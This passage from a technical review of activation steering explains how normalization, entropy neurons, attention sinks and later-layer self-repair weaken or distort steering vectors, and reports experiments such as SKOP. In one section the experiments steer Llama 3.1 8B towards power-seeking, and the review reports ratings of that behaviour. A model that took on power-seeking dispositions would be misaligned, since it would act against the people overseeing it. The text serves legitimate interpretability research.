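Even a fixed outlier changes the effective steering strength when experimenters set it as a fraction of the stream's norm. In the example, a tenth of the norm is about 30, which is three quarters of the length of the ordinary content. In a model without outliers, it would be a tenth of that length. Massive activations can distort the scale further if experimenters average the norm over all tokens. For example, 99 tokens of length 100 and a first token of length 5,000 have an average length of 149. Differences in outliers could therefore partly explain why the largest usable strength varies between models.

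### Steering vectors that contain outlier coordinates

So far the added vector has not changed the outlier, but a vector computed as a difference of means easily can. Suppose the outlier averages 300 on texts that show the behaviour and 294 on texts that do not. This 2 percent difference, perhaps due to punctuation or text length, gives the steering vector a component of 6 in the outlier dimension. If the rest of the vector has length 8, the total length is 10, and the outlier coordinate accounts for 36 percent of the squared length.

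At α = 5, this vector adds 40 to the ordinary coordinates, as before, and raises the outlier from 300 to 330. The gain now falls by 9.6 percent instead of 0.9 percent. At α = −5, the outlier drops to 270 and the gain rises by 9.7 percent. Steering towards a behaviour and away from it could then differ in strength for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. In this case the experimenter has changed the gain directly, without any reaction from the model.

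The outlier coordinate also takes up part of the vector's length. When an experimenter rescales the vector to a fixed length, only 80 percent of that length is in the coordinates that later layers read well, because the learned weights shrink the outlier coordinate almost to zero.

Measurements of how much of a typical steering vector lies in outlier dimensions are hard to find. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) comes closest. It examines directions in which a small change to the steering vector sharply alters behaviour. The component along the harmful directions typically accounts for 1 to 5 percent of a difference-of-means vector's squared length, which makes it 10 to 22 percent as long as the full vector. These directions may not coincide with outlier dimensions, but the result suggests that a small component can cause much of the harm. A direct test would set a steering vector's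 outlier coordinates to zero and compare the modified vector with the original on the same prompts.

### Entropy neurons

Outliers give a model a large divisor, but there is little sign that they adjust it to the activity present. Entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP, do adjust it. They affect the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do this.

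The matrix that turns the final stream into logits responds strongly to some directions of the stream and weakly to others. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 coordinates, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output barely changes the logits directly, but it increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization layer divides the whole stream by a larger number.

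For example, suppose the final stream has length 100 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75. The stream's length rises to 125, and all logit differences shrink to 80 percent of their former size, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. If two tokens share all the probability and start 4 logits apart, the leading token's probability falls from 98.2 to 96.1 percent.

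Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing individual neurons at their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice, once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect on loss. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters.

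These neurons also respond to the input. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. Several entropy neurons changed their activity during the repetition. When they held one of them, neuron 2378, at its average from the first half, the output entropy fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. Holding two of the others slightly raised the entropy.

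The signal came from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict its continuation. Disabling one of these heads substantially lowered neuron 2378's activity, and disabling two more brought the activity close to its level on the first half. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

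This is the clearest case of reactive gain control in a language model, because the divisor changes in response to activity elsewhere, the change is large enough to matter, and freezing the divisor removes most of the effect. However, Stolfo and colleagues ran these tests on normal text, without a steering vector.

A later paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, supports the role of normalization by confirming that these neurons have no effect in GPT-2 models whose normalization layers divide by constants. Those models still predict text almost as well as the originals. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on web text was 2.505 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.480 for a model that had the same extra training but kept it. On a few unusual sequences, the version without LayerNorm was extremely overconfident, as one would expect without a working control on confidence.

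Other findings suggest that entropy neurons do more than rescale. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asked them to complete the same sentence again. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation. In Phi-1.5, this made 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge copy the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. Only 0.4 percent of the answers based on the model's own knowledge switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random sets.

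The effects are small, but rescaling alone should not produce them in every model. Tighidet and colleagues always chose the most likely token, and they also saw switches in Llama-3-8B. That model uses RMSNorm without an offset, so a larger divisor shrinks all its logits by the same factor and cannot change which token is most likely. The neurons must therefore also have changed some logits relative to others.

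Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, offers a possible reason. In ten models, Xu froze the divisor and altered the final stream along the 5 percent of directions to which the logits respond least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens, and a small change in that difference can decide the prediction. The effect varied widely, though, and in some models it was larger than that of random changes in fewer than half the texts.

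The result does not refute the account of entropy neurons, because Xu tested a wider band of directions than the dozen or so in GPT-2 Small and did not test the neurons themselves. Freezing the divisor gives more direct evidence about the six neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined. But a neuron that writes into weakly read directions may still affect the choice between the leading tokens.

### Whether steering activates entropy neurons

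If a steering vector activated entropy neurons, the larger final divisor would reduce the vector's effect on the logits. It would also shrink the differences between all other tokens, much like raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the output probabilities. This could make a successful steering result less certain, but it would not explain why weak steering seems to do nothing, because an intended token that trails the leader would appear more often. For example, if all differences shrank to 80 percent of their size, a token 5 logits behind the leader would go from 0.7 percent as likely as the leader to 1.8 percent.

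*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies directions that track how surprising the latest token was to the model. Steering towards high surprise across layers 0 to 39 raised the output entropy, making the model less confident, and steering towards low surprise did the opposite. Entropy neurons could have caused this, but so could any component that changes the logits directly. The experiment also steered a representation related to uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about what a vector for joy or refusal would do.

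To test whether entropy neurons weaken a steering vector, an experimenter could record the neurons' activations with and without steering, then hold them at their unsteered values while the vector stays in place. If the neurons had been weakening the vector, the gap between the intended token and competing tokens should widen. The test could use the same neurons for a base model and its fine-tuned versions, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that these models largely share their entropy neurons. The paper concluded that these neurons cannot explain why fine-tuned models differ from base models in confidence.

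Strong steering could also make entropy neurons less effective. An entropy neuron that adds 75 to a final stream of length 100 lowers the gain by 20 percent, but if a steering vector has lengthened the stream to 316, the same addition lowers the gain by less than 3 percent. Unless the neuron responds more strongly, the model loses much of its control over confidence. Neuron 2378 normally reduces confidence in repeated text, so this loss of control might contribute to the repetition that appears at very high steering strengths, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

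### Splitting a readout into two factors

An experimenter can calculate whether a weak effect comes from normalization or from what the layers write. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, using 45 transformers, each with two layers, 16 coordinates and 4,051 parameters. They trained the models on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol, the parent, was plus or minus, and the other two, its children, each matched it with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

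With a probability of 0.8, the parent is 80 percent likely to be positive if one child is positive and 94 percent likely if two are. The second child doubles the evidence from 1.39 to 2.77 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the parent is positive and that it is negative. The models approximated this doubling, even though attention averaged the two children and so added the same amount of evidence for two agreeing children as for one.

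To locate the increase, Mohammadpour and Franke wrote the log-odds, apart from a constant, as N/S. N is what the stream contains along the direction that separates the two parent symbols, and S is the final divisor. The change from one child to two is then a product:

change in log-odds = (N₂/N₁) × (S₁/S₂)

The first factor is the written part and the second is the normalization part. Normalization accounted for most of the increase, because the stream's norm fell after the second child. The models represented the three variables (the parent and the two children) by vectors that sum to zero when measured from their mean, so the average of any two is minus half the third. Averaging therefore shortened this part of the stream, which lowered the divisor and amplified the evidence.

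They also ran what amounts to a steering experiment, adding a vector for the parent's value after the attention layer and measuring how far the log-odds moved. The same vector had a larger effect after two children than after one, and the ratio of the two effects closely matched S₁/S₂. So in these models, the normalization gain determined how strongly the vector worked in each context. But the context had set that gain, and the comparison does not measure how much the vector itself changed it. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that the results do not transfer directly to large models.

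The same calculation would work for activation steering, with the unsteered run in place of one child and the steered run in place of two children. Suppose an experimenter expects a readout to double, but it rises by only 50 percent. If the written part doubles and the normalization part is 0.75, the larger divisor explains the whole shortfall. If the written part is 1.5 and the divisor doesn't change, the shortfall comes from what the layers wrote.

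The normalization part can also be large in a full-sized model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares two calculations of each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. One keeps the final divisor fixed, and the other recalculates it without the head. The results differed by an average of 49 percent of the typical contribution, so a steering analysis that assumes a constant divisor could be wrong by a similar amount.

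## Attention sinks and the effect of steering on attention

Normalization layers set the scale of an attention head's input. Inside the head, the softmax does a second division, which sets how much each token contributes to the output and makes each token's share depend on the scores of all the others. Steering could therefore weaken or backfire in attention even if the normalization layers did not change the steering vector.

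### How a sink keeps a head quiet

A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's normalized vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the token itself and all earlier ones, which gives one score s_j per token. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

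output = Σ_j a_j v_j

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the context is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks, because the surplus attention has to go somewhere. In Llama and similar models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that this token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than the average for other tokens. A head can therefore add almost nothing to the output by putting most of its attention on the sink.

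Suppose a sink has a score of 5 and three content tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The sink gets 93 percent of the attention and the content tokens get the other 7 percent. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is 7 percent of what it would be without the sink. The table shows the effect of raising the content scores, as a steering vector might.

| Content scores | Top content token, with the sink | All content, with the sink | Top content token, no sink |
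|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 5% | 7% | 67% |
| 5, 1, 0 | 49% | 51% | 98% |
| 5, 4, 3 | 40% | 60% | 67% |

Adding 3 to only the top content token's score multiplies that token's share of attention by about ten with a sink, but only by about one and a half without one. Adding 3 to all three content scores changes nothing without a sink, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With a sink, the same change raises the content tokens' combined share from 7 to 60 percent.

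*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves a formula that explains the table. It applies to a sink that has a learned score b and contributes nothing to the output:

weight with the sink = weight without the sink × g

g = 1 / (1 + e^(b − L)), where L = log Σ_k e^(s_k) over the content tokens

The factor g is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales the whole output without changing the ranking of the content tokens. In the example, L is 2.4 and b is 5, so g is 0.07.

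The resemblance to V1 is close. With D_j for e^(s_j) and σ for e^b, the attention weight becomes

a_j = D_j / (σ + Σ_k D_k)

which is the divisive normalization equation with n = 1 and γ = 1. Ordinary softmax has no σ, and the sink supplies one. But in most models the sink is a real token whose score depends on the current query, so σ differs from position to position. The division also applies to the weights and not to the values. If steering makes a token's value vector longer, nothing in the head divides that increase.

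A sink also makes a head respond only weakly to small changes in the scores. In the example, raising the top score by 1 increases that token's share of attention from 5 to 12 percent, while raising the score by 3 increases the share to 49 percent, and by 6 to 95 percent. This might partly explain why weak steering has no visible effect, but only where steering works by changing attention scores.

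### When models form sinks

Gu and colleagues tested whether the fixed total of attention weights causes sinks by training small models with different kinds of attention. One kind replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other tokens. They counted the heads in which the first token's average share of attention exceeded a threshold.

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
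|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum of the weights | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The sinks disappeared when the division was removed and returned when it was restored. In a billion-parameter model, sigmoid attention without the division reduced the figure from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a sink needs a small value vector. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector they fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73 percent of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. When they made the fixed value vector longer, attention moved away from the extra key. At the largest length in one series, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5 percent of heads, and the first token was a sink again in 26 percent.

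*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model should act only when a trigger token appears. It proves that a one-layer softmax model that performs well must attend strongly to a sink from every other position. The trained model put nearly all its attention on the first token from those positions. A model with ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, did about as well without a sink.

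If a sink serves as a gate, a model with a separate gate should rely less on sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a gate that multiplies each attention head's output by factors between 0 and 1. They added it to models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are used per token.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
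|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate factors for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Factors shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Factors that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Factors limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate removed most of the sink only when it could nearly close, separately for each head and token. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. A gate that depended on the current representation reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46 to 4.5 percent, while a fixed gate reduced it only to 42 percent. They conclude that sinks act as an implicit gate that depends on the input.

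Attention sinks depend on training as well as architecture. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models trained on too little data, and fewer sinks at low learning rates. When Sun and colleagues trained models to predict only tokens with at least about a thousand tokens of context, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 percent. They suggest that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. Sinks also became rarer when heads had fewer dimensions, probably because there was less room to separate the sink's key from other keys.

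### What a steering vector does in a head with a sink

A vector in the residual stream can affect an attention head by changing the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, or by changing the values that the weights mix. In the refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues, almost all of the most important connections led into values, MLPs and the final output rather than into queries or keys. This fits their result that freezing all attention scores weakened the steering effect only slightly.

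If steering adds the same vector u to every value, the output becomes

Σ_j a_j (v_j + u) = Σ_j a_j v_j + u

because the weights sum to 1. The addition arrives at full size whatever the head attends to. Sinii and colleagues use this argument for a vector near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the vector to the input of a single value head there recovered the benefit that it lost when it skipped attention.

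In the middle layers, a sink should be an exception to this rule. The calculation below is an inference, and no published experiment appears to test it. The first token usually carries massive activations, so normalization shrinks any vector added to it. Suppose the stream has length 100 at ordinary tokens and 5,000 at the first token. An added perpendicular vector of length 20 then has a normalized size of 0.196 at an ordinary token and 0.004 at the first. A head with 93 percent of its attention on the sink passes on an average of 0.017, about 9 percent of what it would pass on if all its attention went to ordinary tokens.

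This large reduction is a poor explanation of why steering fails. The sink reduces the prompt's contribution through that head by about as much, so the balance between the prompt and the steering vector hardly shifts. The sink was also there before steering, so it fails the change test.

A sink can weaken steering reactively only if its share of attention grows in response to the vector. This could happen through the keys. If steering shifts every key by the same amount, all scores for a given query change equally and the softmax cancels the change. But a sink with massive activations keeps nearly the same key, so the shift applies only to the content. In the example, lowering all content scores by 3 would cut the content's share of attention from 7 to 0.4 percent, leaving the head with almost no output. Raising them by 3 would increase that share to 60 percent. The direction depends on the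 vector and the query, so the response won't necessarily oppose steering.

Recording the sink's share of attention at the same tokens with and without the vector would show whether steering changes it. In their freezing experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept every sink at its unsteered share, and steering did not become stronger on average. This suggests that growing sinks were not weakening the refusal vector's effect.

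Refusal may be unusual, though. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) measured the share of attention that audio-language models gave to audio tokens. A steering vector built from instructions changed this share significantly, especially in later layers, while a vector built from audio left it largely unchanged.

### How steering moves attention away from relevant tokens

The best evidence that changes in attention can do harm comes from a method that acts only through attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, which adds a vector r to a head's queries and leaves its keys and values alone. With steering strength λ and d dimensions per head, the score of token j changes by

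δ_j = λ (r·k_j) / √d

Only differences between tokens survive the softmax:

δ_j − δ_i = λ r·(k_j − k_i) / √d

The vector therefore moves attention towards tokens whose keys point more strongly along r, whether or not those tokens matter for the task.

Luo and colleagues call the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80 percent of a head's attention the focus set, and the rest the tail. In contexts of about 250 tokens, the focus set typically had fewer than 30. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking while it worked on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and counted each head at each generated token as one case. At a steering strength of 4, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31 percent of cases, and at least 25 points in 10 percent.

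Some of the resulting errors look like a failure to read the question. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 math problems, steering at a strength of 5 reduced accuracy from 75 to 53 percent. In 11 percent of its answers, the steered model wrongly said that information was missing, an error the unsteered model never made.

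This failure depends on a shared divisor, but the divisor does not weaken the steering vector. The attention weights have a fixed sum, so tokens in the tail can gain attention only if the focus set loses it. Sigmoid attention without the division would not have this constraint, but steering could still directly lower the weights of relevant tokens or raise those of irrelevant ones.

In heads with a strong sink, the focus set can consist of the sink alone. In the example with scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the sink holds more than 80 percent of the attention, so it is the whole focus set by definition. A loss of focus there would mean that a head that had been writing little had started to write more, not that it had stopped reading something useful. Either change could harm an answer, and the measurements would not distinguish between them.

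### Removing the harmful part of the vector

Query-space steering can't be repaired by keeping attention exactly as it was, because that removes the entire effect. Keeping attention approximately the same also fails. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that accounted for just 20 percent of the variation among keys, steering towards truthful answers largely stopped working. Since some movement of attention is necessary, they tried to block only movement from the focus set to the tail.

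Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), starts from 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks. For each head, it takes the differences Δk between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens and averages their products into a matrix:

M = average of Δk Δkᵀ

The average squared change that steering causes in the score gap between a focus token and a tail token is then λ² rᵀMr / d. The method finds the directions that account for 90 percent of the variation in M, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of r that lies along them:

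r_new = r − UUᵀr

For example, suppose a head has two dimensions and the differences between focus and tail keys all lie along the first. The vector (1, 3) then becomes (0, 3), which keeps 95 percent of its length but no longer changes the gap between focus and tail. It can still move attention from one focus token to another. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20 percent of heads where the vector changes the gaps most relative to its length, and uses the original vector in the others.

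The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o rated power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The task score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Query-space steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
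| Residual-stream steering | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |

SKOP kept 94 percent of the increase in power-seeking and 99 percent of the increase in truthfulness that plain steering produced, and it recovered 88 percent of the lost task performance. On the mathematics problems where plain steering had reduced accuracy to 53 percent, accuracy with SKOP was 70 percent, and only 1 percent of answers claimed that information was missing. The losses under plain steering were large partly because Luo and colleagues used whichever strength produced the most of the target behaviour.

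A control experiment supports the proposed cause. Shortening the vectors in the affected heads to the length they have under SKOP, without changing their direction, gave almost the same truthfulness score as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1). But the average on two of the task benchmarks was 36.4, compared with 62.6 with SKOP. SKOP's higher task scores therefore do not come from weaker steering.

The other control split the vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered only the 20 percent of heads most at risk. The task score is again the average of two benchmarks.

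| Vector | Truthfulness | Task score | Cases in which focus fell by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 12% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 57% |

The part of the steering vector that SKOP keeps produces most of the steering effect and little of the damage. The removed part can also steer when its norm is large enough, but it does far more damage. Much of the harm from strong query-space steering therefore comes from the vector's direction, and a gain control mechanism isn't needed to explain that harm.

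Steering also weakened in longer contexts. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in a long text.

| | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Used quotation marks, query-space steering | 88.5% | 36.4% |
| Used quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 71.6% |
| Found the fact, no steering | 100% | 97.8% |
| Found the fact, query-space steering | 99.5% | 72.6% |
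| Found the fact, SKOP | 99.8% | 88.2% |

Competition for attention can explain why steering harms retrieval more in longer texts. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token receives 96 percent of the attention. If steering narrows the gap by 2, its share falls to 75 percent. With 16,000 other tokens, the same change reduces its share from 58 to 16 percent. The loss is larger in the longer text because more tokens contribute to the shared divisor.

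The loss of formatting is harder to interpret. Steering clearly weakens as the pool grows, but SKOP prevents much of this loss by changing the vector without changing the division. The experiment covered only one model and one formatting instruction, so it's unclear whether other behaviours weaken in the same way.

These results also don't show that rerouted attention causes the damage from ordinary residual-stream steering, which reduced task performance even more. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together. Cheng and colleagues' freezing method could separate these effects if experimenters applied it to benchmarks as well as refusal. If accuracy on mathematics recovered when the steered model used the attention weights from the unsteered run, rerouting would be the likely cause.

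### Whether steering the first token disrupts the sink

Many experimenters add the vector at every position, including the first, and this could do a lot of damage if it breaks the sink. In the earlier example, removing the sink would make the head's output about 14 times as large, and many heads would be affected at once. Gu and colleagues report that removing learned sinks from models trained with them significantly reduced performance.

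No published experiment appears to have measured whether ordinary steering breaks attention sinks, but massive activations form early in the network, which suggests that it usually doesn't. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, these activations form between the second and seventh layers, so steering in the middle layers should leave the sink intact.

Steering in the first few layers is riskier. The output of the MLP that writes the massive activations scales with the square of the first token's alignment with one direction, so a steering vector that turned a fully aligned token by 45 degrees would halve that output. But half of an activation in the thousands would still be much larger than the token's other activations, so a moderate vector might do no harm.

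Steering could also create a sink where none existed. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. Rotating the hidden state of an ordinary token towards that of the beginning-of-text marker produced a sink with massive activations at that position. A steering vector with a large component in the same direction might do this at many tokens. Such a vector would be unusual, because the two sets of texts used to compute a difference of means normally both contain the marker, so its contribution should cancel.

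Leaving the first token unsteered would not protect every sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that moving the beginning-of-text marker to position 16 produced a sink there, while the sink measure at the first position in Llama 2 7B fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that an end-of-text marker inserted into a passage became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of tests on a model without gates. In GPT-2, however, the sink depends mainly on position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing the first position's signal eliminated the sink, but removing the marker's own signal did not. To leave the sinks unsteered, an experimenter would have to locate them in each model and prompt.

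The effect also depends on where the vector is added. Adding it after the normalization layer changes the sink's value by the same amount as every other token's. A head with 93 percent of its attention on the sink would then output the steering vector at full size but the prompt's content at only 7 percent. Luo and colleagues tested a method that adds the vector at this point. It had the highest truthfulness score (81.6) and the lowest mathematics accuracy (10.2 percent) of all the methods they compared on Llama 3.1 8B. Both results fit this account, but the method also changes queries and keys, so the sink may not be the cause.

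### Steering models without sinks

Models with gated or sigmoid attention would make good comparisons, but no study appears to have steered them alongside matching softmax models. In a gated model, the gate depends directly on the current token's normalized vector, so a steering vector could open or close it without changing any attention score. The first token's massive activations would also shrink, so they would no longer protect it against added vectors. Either difference could make steering stronger or weaker, depending on the vector.

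Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without gates on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, and such a pair would suit the test. Experimenters would need to build a separate vector for each model and set its strength relative to the length of the ordinary content. They could then compare steering in short and long contexts. They would also have to measure both models' unsteered performance at each length, because the gated model might steer better in long contexts simply because it handles them better in general. After an extension to 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

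## Later layers that cancel or absorb an added vector

Normalization layers and attention weaken a steering vector by division. Later layers can also weaken its effect without division, either by writing a vector that partly cancels it or by writing almost what they would have written without it. In the second case, the steering vector stays in the residual stream but has little influence. The broad version of the gain control explanation includes both responses.

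### Self-repair and erasure

Researchers first noticed this kind of opposition when they removed parts of models and did less damage than they expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed the attention output of one layer at a time by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts. For each layer, they measured how much the output directly adds to the logit of the most likely token (its direct effect), and how far that logit fell when they removed the output and let all later layers respond.

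Removing a layer should lower the predicted token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the removal can also disrupt the layers that follow. McGrath and colleagues found a smaller drop for most prompts and layers. In one example, after a removal at layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

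Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less after a removal. For removals at middle layers, the extra attention and the smaller reduction from MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. MLPs accounted for more of the compensation when the removal was deeper, and for nearly all of it at layer 23 of 32.

A simple mathematical model from the same paper distinguishes erasure from backup. An early component contributes x, a later one responds with f, and the result is y = x + f. If f = −x, the later component erases whatever the early one writes. If f is zero when x has its normal value but replaces x when x is missing, the later component is a backup. When the early component is removed, a drop in erasure and a rise in backup both look like repair. But steering adds a vector, and only erasure clearly predicts that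 later layers will oppose it. A backup would weaken steering only if it wrote less than usual when the vector had already supplied its output.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the erasure to single neurons. They removed an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron that contributed most to this compensation had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and removing the head weakened that effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution on more than 40 percent of the tokens examined.

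Different neurons did the erasing on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens. So an experimenter can't test whether erasure weakens a steering vector simply by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

Copy suppression is a form of erasure in which some attention heads lower the logit of a token that earlier layers already favour if the same token appeared earlier in the text. When researchers removed the heads that favoured the token, the suppressing heads lowered its logit less. A steering vector that promotes particular words could trigger the same suppression. Because the suppressing heads respond to repeated words rather than to joy, a joy vector might then raise "happy" less in a prompt that already contains "happy" than in one that doesn't, but raise "ecstatic" equally in both.

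In the experiment that most resembles steering, Rushing and Nanda multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, in proportion to the amount added, while other heads contributed more. An added signal can therefore either suppress or amplify the component that normally writes it.

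Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation called iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Later layers would then write less of anything a steering vector already supplies and would counteract a vector that makes the guess worse. But some heads, such as induction heads, do not seem to have backups, so the explanation probably covers only part of what a model does.

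### Adjacent layers that write opposing vectors

Erasure also happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the combined attention and MLP output that each layer adds to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. They compared these outputs across layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

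In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the output of each layer in the first two thirds of the model tended to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it. The average similarity between the two was about −0.2, and it went as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. If every layer only added new content or reinforced old content, the similarities should be zero or positive, as they mostly were for layers further apart.

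A similarity of −0.2 is small, but it is much further from zero than chance would produce in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, where the similarity between random vectors typically deviates from zero by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real layers write mostly into 500 to 800 directions, which raises the deviation expected by chance, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers on different tokens. The average similarity was then −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If the layers wrote in fixed opposite directions regardless of the token, the similarity would still be clearly negative in this comparison, so the opposition must depend on the token.

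Models learn this opposition between layers during pretraining. OLMo 7B had no consistent opposition after 5 percent of training. It appeared at about 21 percent, after half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread to more layers. It is also more common on tokens whose meaning depends on their context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had about 12 pairs of opposing layers on average, the word "sustainability" had fewer than 8, and the marker at the start of the text had none.

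To find out whether the later layer reacts to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues changed the earlier layer's output a before the next layer read it:

input = (stream before a) + (1 + s)a

Setting s = 0 leaves the output a unchanged, s = 1 doubles it, and s = −1 removes it. As s increased from −1 to 1, the similarity between the next layer's output and a fell almost linearly. When a was removed, the similarity was positive, so the next layer supplied some of what was missing. This is the best evidence that the next layer's opposition grows in response to the signal.

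A later layer can oppose an added vector more strongly as the addition grows and still leave most of it in place. Suppose an earlier and a later layer each write a vector of length 10, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.2. The later layer then removes 2 of the earlier layer's 10. If an experimenter doubles the earlier output and the similarity falls to −0.3, the later layer removes 3 of the 20, so it cancels only 1 of the extra 10. To cancel all of the extra 10, it would have to write 12 against the earlier layer's direction, which is more than its whole output.

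The opposition also weakens when the amplification becomes very large. Patrawala and colleagues report that this decline starts above twofold amplification in their main text but above threefold in an appendix, and they suggest that the mechanism saturates. Some limit is to be expected, because normalization bounds the size of any layer's output.

### Which directions the next layer cancels

A layer opposes only some of the vectors added to its input. Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian J to calculate how a layer responds to small additions. J is a table of how much each coordinate of the layer's output changes when each coordinate of its input rises slightly. A small addition Δ changes the output by JΔ, so the stream after the layer changes by Δ + JΔ.

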